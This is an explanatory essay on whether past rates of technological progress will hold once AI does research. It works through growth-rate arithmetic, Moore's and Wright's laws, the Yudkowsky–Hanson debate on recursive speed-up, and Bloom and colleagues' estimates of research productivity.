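# Will historical rates of technological and social progress persist through an AI transition?

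## What it means for a rate of progress to persist

Forecasts of technology usually start from a rate of improvement observed in the past. Computer chips, solar panels, the productivity of whole economies and, lately, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved steadily enough that forecasters extend the trends ten or thirty years ahead. People did nearly all of the research behind those trends. The AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over most of the work that people do now, including research. Whether past rates of progress will hold during and after the transition matters to anyone who plans around them.

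A forecaster might have forty years of data on the cost of some technology, with points that lie close to a line, and expect AI systems to do the research from now on. Whether she is justified in extending the line depends on what it measures and what produced it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, on questions that can't be scientifically proven. This seems too pessimistic about part of the dispute. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "persist" to mean different things, which clear definitions can resolve. Another part is about cause and effect, to which evidence is relevant.

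### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is a proportional change per unit of time. Something that grows by 7.2% a year is 1.072 times as large after one year, 1.072 × 1.072 times as large after two, and almost exactly twice as large after ten. Its doubling time is therefore ten years, which can be approximated well by dividing 70 by the percentage. If it starts at 100, it reaches 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty, 800 after thirty and 1,600 after forty. Plotted on an ordinary scale, these points curve upwards more and more steeply. On a logarithmic scale, they fall on a straight line because equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600.

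Falling costs follow the same arithmetic. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) write the rule as p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), where p(0) is the starting cost and μ the yearly rate, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. Taking logarithms gives log p(t) = log p(0) + μt, a straight line with slope μ. The famous example of such a line is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Solar panels are another example. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year, which halves it about every six and a half years. But the price of coal fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend, and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive.

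Farmer and Lafond tested whether such trends continue by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past data alone and comparing each forecast with what followed. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. This supports extrapolating trends in ordinary times. It helps the forecaster with the forty years of data much less, because people were doing the research before and after every break in the sample.

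### Four things that could stay the same

Someone who expects a rate of progress to persist may mean any of four things: that each year will bring the same absolute gain, that each year will bring the same percentage growth, that progress will keep accelerating in the same pattern, or that each unit of effort will bring the same gain as before, however much effort the year contains.

An invented example shows how much the claims differ. Suppose an index of some technology's performance was 64 forty years ago and reached 80, 120, 210 and 420 at the ends of the four decades since. It grew by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% in those decades. Research effort also grew, from 3,200 researcher-years (one researcher working for one year) in the first decade to 5,800, 8,100 and 10,000 in the next three. AI systems now take over the research and do the equivalent of 30,000 researcher-years of work in the next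 decade.

| What stays the same from here on | Sum for the next decade | Index after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain of the last decade | 420 + 210 | 630 |
| Percentage growth of the last decade | 420 × 2 | 840 |
| Pattern of acceleration (25 points more growth each decade) | 420 × 2.25 | 945 |
| Gain per unit of effort | 420 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 3,360 |

The figure of 3,360 assumes that doubling the index will keep taking about 10,000 researcher-years, as it did throughout the forty years, so 30,000 would produce three doublings. (Growth of 25% is roughly a third of a doubling, and took roughly a third as many researcher-years.) A forecaster who instead assumed a constant gain in index points, at the last decade's rate of 210 points per 10,000 researcher-years, would get 1,050. That assumption fits the early record badly, because at that rate the first decade's work should have added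 67 points and it added 16.

Holding the gain per unit of effort fixed can also produce a low forecast. If the next decade brought only 5,000 researcher-years, the index would grow by half a doubling and end at 594, lower than any figure in the table. A forecaster who uses this method has to forecast effort as well, and has to assume that the effort needed for each doubling stays constant, which may not be true of a real technology.

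Economists disagree about whether American productivity grows by a constant percentage or a constant amount each year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, and economists use it as a rough gauge of technology. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) compares two forecasts that could have been made in 1983 from the TFP figures since 1947. One assumes a constant percentage increase each year, and the other a constant amount. Both fit the earlier figures equally well, but over the years 1984 to 2019 the constant-percentage forecast runs well above the actual figures, while the constant-amount forecast stays close to them.

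Philippon estimates that TFP has risen by 0.0245 each year from a level of 1 in 1947. That is growth of 2.45% at first and about half as much forty years later, when the level has doubled. George therefore sees a slowdown in these figures, while Daniela sees a rate that has persisted for seventy years. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also favors Daniela's model, using a statistical comparison that started by assigning it a low probability. The two working papers share an author, so they are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Even the additive pattern holds only within long periods. Philippon finds that the annual American increment changed around 1930, after electricity had spread widely. He also estimates that it takes at least ten years of new data to tell the two models apart, and so to know which one to extrapolate into an AI transition.

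*Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019), a paper on how people weigh money now against money later, states a general rule for choosing between rates in terms of wealth: the correct rate is the one that stays stable. That is the percentage rate if wealth compounds and the additive rate if wealth grows by steady additions; in each case the other rate drifts. The rule is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't show why a rate is stable. A rate can be stable for forty years because the effort behind it grew smoothly over that time.

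Accelerating trends are even harder to extrapolate. Fisher and Severini recount how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasters who expect curves to flatten have also been wrong. Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions like Adams's, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected the share of people using the internet to level off at about 72%. In the United States, it is now around 92%.

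Even so, the record clearly shows some accelerations. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) list the doublings of the human population since the year 0. The first took 1,100 years and the latest, completed around 2000, took 40. Farmer and Lafond note that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long spans, so Moore's law may be a fair approximation only over fifty years or less. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of recent acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. If that is right, a forecaster who extends the latest percentage growth in AI is predicting that the acceleration will stop.

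Davidson and colleagues also distinguish the speed-up when AI first takes over research from any acceleration afterwards. Progress could rise to ten times its old rate and then stay constant at the new one.

### What the effort is

Optimisation capacity is the ability of people, institutions or machines to find improvements. It depends on their number, skill, speed and tools. A laboratory can increase its optimisation capacity by hiring more staff or by buying better microscopes for the staff it has.

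Optimisation capacity is related to "optimisation power", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, gives his equation, in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort applied to making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how difficult it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "optimisation power" differently in *Measuring Optimization Power*, to mean how small a target an agent hits within the space of possible outcomes. His term measures success at steering the world towards any goal, whereas optimisation capacity concerns the search for improvements.

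Skill and speed are hard to count, so the available data mostly record research effort, a cruder measure. Research effort is the measurable part of optimisation capacity. It is the flow of labour (and, where stated, equipment) put into finding improvements. The number of scientists is a tolerable proxy before the AI transition, but it could be badly misleading during the transition, because a thousand copies of an AI system, each working ten times as fast as a person, would not appear in employment statistics.

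Research effort affects how fast a technology improves, while the technology's level depends on all the effort put into it so far. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a firm that doubles its research staff does not immediately double its level of technology. In their accounting, 200 people working for one year add as much to cumulative effort as 100 people working for two.

### The calendar reading and the effort reading

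A steady past trend can be read in two ways, which differ on what would happen if someone changed the amount of research effort. On the calendar reading, the trend would keep its pace per year even if effort changed greatly. On the effort reading, the pace depends on effort, so doubling the effort would raise the pace and halving it would lower the pace, though not necessarily in proportion.

A smooth record cannot settle the matter, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show exactly why. They compare a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, with Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. (Production is not research, but accumulated production can stand in for much of the work that has gone into a product.) Write y for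 the logarithm of cost and x for the logarithm of cumulative production. Leaving out random noise, the two laws are:

- Moore: y(t) − y(t−1) = μ
- Wright: y(t) − y(t−1) = ω·[x(t) − x(t−1)]

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, the bracketed term in Wright's law always equals g, so y changes by ωg each year. The two laws are then the same equation, with μ = ωg, and no amount of data from periods of constant growth can distinguish them.

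Wright's law and a time trend give different forecasts when an intervention changes how fast production grows. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that cumulative production doubles every two years. Both methods then predict that a cost of 100 will fall to about 33 in ten years. If a government buys enough of the product to make production double every year, Wright's law predicts a cost of about 11, while the time trend still predicts 33. If demand slumps and doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts 57, and the time trend again predicts 33. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a time trend is just as good, and more convenient, for forecasting business as usual, but that forecasting the effect of a policy requires Wright's law, provided that experience really does cause the fall in cost. A forecaster who expects AI to take over the research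 is not forecasting business as usual.

When progress is plotted against time, time stands in for causes that accumulate steadily over the years, and much of what accumulates may be effort the forecaster has not measured. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, say that a time trend picks up knowledge spillovers from other industries and general improvement in a country's economic institutions. They also cite work on energy technologies in which the time trend tended to absorb the effect of research and development.

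The scope of an intervention matters as well as its size. A solar panel maker may find that its costs fall every year regardless of what it spends on research, because the improvements come from chemists and toolmakers elsewhere. If the firm alone doubled its research effort, its costs would keep falling at about the same rate, as the calendar reading implies. If AI doubled the effort of the chemists and toolmakers too, costs might immediately fall faster, contrary to that reading.

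Each reading can be partly right. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American arms production in the Second World War, when military needs drove output up and then down. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend. The half attributed to the time trend may still be the result of people's effort. But some processes take a fixed amount of time regardless of effort. For example, a medical trial with a ten-year follow-up takes ten years however many doctors work on it.

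For AI itself, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a theoretical model to predict how changing the growth of one input, computing power, would affect progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In the model, its growth rate is causally proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of the time horizon.

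### Three subjects

The word "progress" covers at least three things that people measure in different ways. AI capability is what AI systems can do, shown by test scores or the length of the tasks they complete. Technology in general includes everything from crop yields to solar panel prices, and people usually measure its progress by unit costs and productivity. Social progress is improvement in how people live together and treat one another, judged by a stated measure, such as the homicide rate, or by a moral standard. Past rates may persist through an AI transition for one of these but not for another.

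## Progress per calendar year and progress per year of research

Moore's law has the same ambiguity as the falling costs that Lafond and colleagues studied. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed this out in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might improve. He compares the hypothesis that computing speed grows exponentially with calendar time to the hypothesis that it grows exponentially with the time researchers spend thinking, experimenting and building. Both fit the past equally well, because human brains have always run at the same speed and every researcher gets through one year of thought per calendar year.

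Progress per calendar year and progress per year of research give different forecasts once the researchers speed up. Yudkowsky imagines chip engineers who are uploads (human minds running as software) and run on the chips they design. He doesn't think this will happen, but he uses the scenario because, in principle, it changes only the researchers' speed.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

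Write t for calendar time, s for the speed of computers and y for subjective time, which is the time that passes for the researchers. Moore's law is then s = R(t), where R is an exponential curve. (The original law counts transistors, but Yudkowsky uses the name for the whole family of exponential trends in computing.) The argument has four steps:

1. For human researchers y = t, so s = R(t) and s = R(y) describe the same data.
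2. If research drives the trend, s = R(y) will still hold when the researchers' speed changes.
3. Researchers who run on the chips get through s years of thought in each calendar year, so dy/dt = s.
4. Therefore dy/dt = R(y).

In Yudkowsky's units, R(y) = e^y, and the solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C depends on the starting point. The solution goes to infinity as t approaches C.

If speed starts at 1 and doubles with every 18 months of research, then dy/dt = 2^(y/18), which gives s = 1/(1 − t·ln 2/18). The denominator reaches zero after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a cruder calculation in which the researchers move to faster chips only after each doubling. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. The continuous version is quicker because the researchers benefit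 from each small improvement immediately.

| Chip speed compared with the start | Months needed if progress follows the calendar | Months needed if it follows research, with upgrades after each doubling | Months needed if it follows research, with continuous upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| 4 times | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 times | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 64 times | 108 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
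| Unlimited | never | 36 | 26 |

Yudkowsky says known physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time, so the last row is not a literal prediction and R must flatten somewhere. But the equation dy/dt = R(y) works for any shape of R. He supposes that in the ordinary human world chips would stagnate from 2020 to 2030, before a hard-won breakthrough. Uploads would also need ten years of thought to get past this plateau. If they reached it while running at 64 times human speed, it would take them about eight weeks of calendar time. At twice human speed it would take five years, and if the plateau began on the day they moved onto the chips, it would take the full ten. An obstacle can therefore cancel most of the speed-up if it comes early, but it hardly matters if it comes late.

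Yudkowsky also switches the feedback on all at once. *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a 2020 blog post, replaces the switch with an S-shaped curve, so that a system can apply a growing share of its ability to improving itself. Growth then departs from the old trend earlier and more smoothly. With one choice of settings, scaled so that the economy at first doubles every 23 years, gradual feedback produces successive doublings that take about nine, four and one years. A sudden switch produces two doublings of 23 years, then one of about a year. The post uses hand-picked settings, so these results illustrate the shape of growth but don't predict dates.

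### Using faster computers

Yudkowsky uses a comparison to investing to argue that designing chips on computers does not by itself make Moore's law strongly self-reinforcing. If a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments, his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% every year. The more an unexpected $10,000 would change his later income, the stronger the feedback.

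Yudkowsky applies the same test to Intel. He guessed that if its engineers could only use computers from 1998, ten years out of date, chips would double in speed every 19 months instead of every 18. If they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't learn how they were made, he guessed the doubling would take 17 months. If the engineers were uploads running on computers, however, chips from six doublings ahead would immediately multiply the pace of progress by 64, because the engineers themselves would think faster.

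Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, disagreed in the comments, writing that progress probably rises almost in proportion to computing power. Engineers have to find the slowest paths through a chip and check their fixes with physical simulations, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster.

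Yudkowsky had told an earlier critic that Intel could link many 1998 machines together and still spend little of its income on computers. Harris replied that this often fails, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and harder to change. Yudkowsky accepted that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulation. He then asked whether Moore's law should slow down, since individual processors had stopped getting faster. Harris expected parallel computing to preserve most of the benefit for about ten years. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky notes that transistor density stayed on trend even though the trend in processor speed broke down in 2004.

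Harris's estimate undermines Yudkowsky's guess less than it first appears to. The number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving that process requires physical experiments. Harris assumed that faster computers would not speed up this work at all, which he considered very conservative. Under that assumption, engineers would design chips far more quickly, but the number of transistors per chip would grow at almost its old rate.

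But his account raises a problem for the derivation. Suppose that a new chip takes twice as much computation to simulate as the last one. Human engineers with computers twice as fast still get the result overnight. So do uploads who think twice as fast, but to them the wait feels like two nights. The uploads' computers never get faster relative to their own thinking, whereas human engineers' computers did throughout the history of Moore's law. The historical curve R includes the benefit of those faster computers, so progress per year of thought would probably be slower for the uploads than it was for people.

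Another commenter, Tim Tyler, objected that the test covers only Intel. Intel's chips help people elsewhere write software and build equipment that Intel then uses. The test would include those gains if everyone, not just Intel, got faster computers.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson questioned whether feedback implies acceleration at all. Growth factors can form a loop, each helping the next to grow, without making growth accelerate. He also called Yudkowsky's model extremely stark, because it left out what even the simplest growth models usually include: labour, capital such as factories, and some allowance for diminishing returns. In a post later that month, he added that an explosive loop would have to be much stronger than whatever effects were muting it.

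Yudkowsky replied that by "recursion" he meant replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), and that the outcome depends on F. If F is flat or bounded, the system can stay stuck for a billion years. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) can speed itself up by optimising its own code, but only once. He thought the useful question about Intel was how much its progress would change if it had much more or much less computing power. Hanson answered that he could not see how to apply the distinction between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one to realistic models.

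The two men agree that the shape of the curve matters, and a hypothetical example shows how much. A chip industry has doubled chip speeds every 18 months. Each doubling may have taken the same amount of research as the one before, or it may have taken more, with the industry hiring enough people to keep up. The industry then stops hiring, and its researchers start to run as software on the chips they design, moving to the faster chips after each doubling.

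| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Past growth in staff every 18 months | Next three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | none | 18, 9, 4.5 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.5 times | 18, 13.5, 10.1 |
| Twice as much | 2 times | 18, 18, 18 |
| Three times as much | 3 times | 18, 27, 40.5 |

All four industries have the same history of chip speeds. The first two accelerate towards infinite speed, which they reach after 36 and 72 months. The third continues at its old pace, even though its researchers keep getting faster, and the fourth slows down. Yudkowsky's derivation describes the first industry. His premise that human researchers ran at a constant speed is true, but it doesn't show that research effort was constant, because real chip makers kept hiring more researchers. In 2013 he acknowledged that Intel's investment grew exponentially, but added that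 computing power doubled faster than investment did. If that comparison measures effort correctly, Intel belongs between the first and third industries, and its progress would still accelerate.

### Faster, more numerous and better researchers

In the derivation, Yudkowsky also assumes that everything around the researchers speeds up. Customers and investors run on the chips too, and robots give the uploads hands and senses as fast as their thoughts. If hands and senses lag behind, he says, forecasters should use the curve for those technologies instead of R. His 2013 report adds that these technologies have improved more slowly than computers, so very fast researchers would soon be waiting for slow robots to carry out their experiments.

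Even a short fixed delay limits how fast progress can get. If three of the original 18 months are an unavoidable factory delay, only the other 15 halve with each doubling. The doublings take 18 months, then 10.5, then 6.75, and approach three months each. Progress therefore approaches six times its original speed but never becomes infinitely fast.

Fields differ in how much they would gain from faster thinking. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers schedule every minute on their telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. Mathematicians need little besides thought. Because most laboratories close at night, he infers that researchers' brains, not their instruments, limit most fields. This is reasonable for modest speed-ups but not for large ones, because a laboratory that uses its instruments eight hours a day can only triple that use before it needs more of them. Once instruments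 become the constraint, he expects more investment in faster ones, though he accepts that building them takes longer than rewriting software.

A "year of research" can also mean different things. Yudkowsky argues in the 2008 post that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. He also argues that a chimpanzee, with a brain about a quarter the size of a person's, can't do in four years what a person does in one. He therefore ranks extra researchers below faster or larger minds, and better-designed minds above both. The ranking is informal, and he admits he has little data on how human intelligence changes with brain size.

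Some of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and says this substantially weakens the evidence. Readers of *New report*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the 2013 work, also disagreed about large groups. One pointed to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where thousands of people do work that no small team could. AI systems may also coordinate better than people because they can copy skills directly from one another.

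These differences affect how to interpret the historical record. Yudkowsky thinks that science has advanced at a roughly constant pace despite enormous growth in the number of scientists. If he is right, Priya, who measures effort by counting scientists, would conclude that progress hardly responds to effort and that the calendar reading is close to the truth. Tom, who thinks that researchers' speed of thought is what matters, would say that the pace stayed constant because nobody's brain got faster. Tom could be right, but we can't test his view directly against the historical record because human thinking speed has never changed much.

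### Which curves does history rule out?

Yudkowsky once asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph that extended Moore's law far into the future. It showed $1,000 computers reaching the power of a human brain, then a thousand times that, then a billion times, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky wanted to know why chips would keep improving at the old pace once such powerful minds were designing them. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the designers' abilities.

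This is the third row of the table above, and it offers a possible mechanism for the calendar reading. Yudkowsky thinks this mechanism requires an unlikely coincidence. He argues that if improving chips were hard enough to prevent acceleration, human engineers would have made slower than exponential progress, yet their progress was exponential. That argument works if the number of engineers stayed constant but fails if it grew, because the third industry has steady exponential progress both before and after its researchers move onto chips. Yudkowsky can answer with his claim that computing power grew faster than Intel's investment, but the argument then depends on measurements of effort rather than on the smoothness of Moore's law.

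He also says Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the pace the industry expected from Moore's law. If so, the trend was partly a target, and a firm that kept the same target could use faster researchers to cut its costs instead of improving chips faster.

Yudkowsky uses an extreme case to argue against measuring progress by the calendar. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. If the next doubling under Moore's law still took 18 months, they would have 1.5 million years to think about it, and it is very hard to believe they would need that long. This example refutes the idea that chips double every 18 months however quickly their designers think. We can infer much less from it about researchers who are ten times as fast as people and rely on ordinary factories.

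Yudkowsky says he and Hanson disagree partly about method. Hanson favours the outside view, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better from last year's date than from this year's plan. Hanson compares AI with earlier economic transitions, such as those to farming and industry. Yudkowsky relies on the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a past pattern may not hold once policy changes. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the American central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank began to accept more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted.

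Lucas's warning that old relationships may break applies well to the AI transition, which changes who does the research. But a forecaster still needs to know what will replace those relationships. Hanson also wants new concepts to prove useful on familiar cases before anyone applies them to distant ones. That is fair, and the concept of "difficulty" can meet this standard if researchers measure how much work each past improvement took. The outside view also has a problem, because forecasters choose different comparisons. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and one online commenter chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

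The 2013 report proposes making the dispute more precise by having each side write down curves relating investment to results, in enough detail that anyone could calculate their implications, and state which curves it thinks history rules out. Researchers would then express the rival views in a common model and, if possible, estimate how likely each remaining curve is. Yudkowsky doubts that one growth law covers everything. For example, each time a fixed chess program's computing power is multiplied by the same factor, its rating rises by roughly the same amount, whereas multiplying investment in chips has multiplied their performance. These facts are compatible because they concern different kinds of investment.

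Yudkowsky himself expects the surviving curves to imply an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less, but he did not carry out the full calculation. A later model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, comes out between the sceptics and those who expect extremely rapid and sustained gains. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the side predictions that the two men made in their debate, puts Hanson slightly ahead. (FOOM is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast rise in one AI system's abilities.)

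The original argument shows that both hypotheses fit the record of Moore's law, but not that thinking time is the right measure. Yudkowsky prefers thinking time because people already know that chips improve through engineers' work rather than the passage of calendar time. Someone who believes that factories and experiments set the pace can accept his mathematics and still reject his choice of thinking time. Deciding between the hypotheses would require evidence from periods when research effort sped up or slowed down relative to the calendar.

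## What past data show about effort and time

Economists who study growth have a standard equation that includes the calendar reading and the effort reading as special cases. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in the whole economy, and economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips and crops. Write A for the level of a technology, E for research effort and t for time. Leaving out a constant multiplier, the equation is:

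dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the speed at which the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A turns it into a growth rate, g_A:

g_A = A^(−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to current research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further growth becomes as the technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce. If β is 0, they can sustain the same growth rate forever.

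On the calendar reading, λ is 0, so effort drops out of the equation. Growth is then steady only if β is also 0. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that economists assume this when they treat technological growth as coming from outside the economy. On the effort reading, λ is greater than 0.

Suppose that λ and β are both positive and g_A is constant. The right side of the equation must then be constant too, so the drag from A^(−β) has to cancel the push from E^λ. The drag grows at the rate β·g_A and the push at the rate λ·g_E, where g_E is the growth rate of effort. Setting the two equal gives:

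g_A = (λ/β) · g_E = r · g_E

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. If 1,000 researchers improve a battery by 7% a year, it doubles in about ten years. If λ and β are both 1, the same 1,000 researchers would then improve it by only 3.5% a year, and the firm would need 2,000 to keep up the old pace. Effort has to grow as fast as the battery improves, so r is 1. If β were 0.5, about 1,400 researchers would be enough, and r would be 2. In both cases, a constant rate of progress needs growing effort. With a constant number of researchers, the battery would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

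### How much research each improvement takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they calculate the "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the average income of highly educated workers. This counts spending on equipment as well as salaries, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers if firms pay them less. They then divide each field's growth rate by this number to get its research productivity.

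For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years while research effort rose 18-fold. Other ways of adding up the spending give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold, or about 350-fold if Intel stands for the whole industry. The Intel figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

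Most of the other fields in the study show a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Research on better seeds rose 6-fold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009. Cotton is a partial exception, because its research productivity rose if research on pests and weeds is also counted.

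In medicine, the researchers measured effort by counting clinical trial publications. Each publication on a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. Research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s, however, so improvements may get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

Across the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the publicly traded companies studied.

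### Returns in different fields

These figures give rough values of r. Doubling every two years means growing about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Effort in chips grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 35/7, or 5. The table gives values for other fields, calculated as 1/β from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, assuming that λ is 1. The values for crops are ranges because they are based on both narrower and broader measures of research.

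| Field | Period | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (transistor count) | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed companies (sales) | three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans (yield) | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat (yield) | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn (yield) | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

In the long run, each doubling of research effort supports about five doublings of the transistor count but raises total factor productivity by only about a quarter. Research productivity has nevertheless fallen slightly faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues explain that firms expanded chip research unusually quickly, probably because better chips are useful almost everywhere, and so used up the easier improvements sooner.

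The value for chips also helps with Yudkowsky's thought experiment about researchers who run on the chips they design. The outcome there depends on whether each doubling takes much more research than the last. With these figures, each doubling took about 1.15 times as much research as the one before, so progress would accelerate strongly if the researchers doubled in speed with every doubling of the chips. Progress would still accelerate with the figures for Intel alone, whose effort grew by 13.6% a year, because r is about 2.6. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that computing power outgrew investment, provided that effort caused the progress and that chip factories could keep up.

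The values of r are less comparable across fields than they look, because they depend on how progress is measured. Doubling the number of transistors in a given area means shrinking the width of each one by only about 30%. Measuring progress by width would therefore halve the growth rate and give an r of about 2.5 instead of 5 for the same history. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that should eventually grow exponentially if effort does. This narrows the choice but doesn't settle whether to use a transistor's width or its area. So an r of 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy doesn't mean that chip research is 17 times as rewarding.

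### Disputes about the measurements

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold rather than falling 18-fold, because the yearly gain in transistors per chip was over a million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, similarly asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark.

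Bloom and colleagues concede part of this objection. They call their definition "just a convenient definition" and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. That is the right question for a forecaster extending a growth rate. The objection is a good reason not to conclude from the chip data that human ingenuity is running out.

Whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms matters less for crops and the whole economy. Guzey and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues treat crop yields and American total factor productivity (TFP) as growing exponentially, though both have grown by roughly constant amounts. Philippon found the same pattern for TFP. But if the yearly gain stayed the same while effort rose many times over, each unit of effort produced less by either measure.

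In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted absolute gains because life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Guzey and colleagues reply that if researchers always choose the measure on which past progress looks constant, they will find falling productivity whenever the number of scientists rises. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between fields. Still, keeping up the historical pace has taken more and more effort, whether progress was steady in absolute or percentage terms.

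TFP is also a poor measure of technology. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the transistor count rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. TFP also barely captures free services such as Wikipedia. Erdil and colleagues note that one set of official data implies that Chinese TFP grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another implies growth near zero. An r of 0.3 for the economy could therefore be badly wrong. It is more certain that research productivity has fallen. If it had stayed constant, 23 times the effort would have raised growth from 1.5% a year to about 35%, and no plausible measurement error could hide growth that fast.

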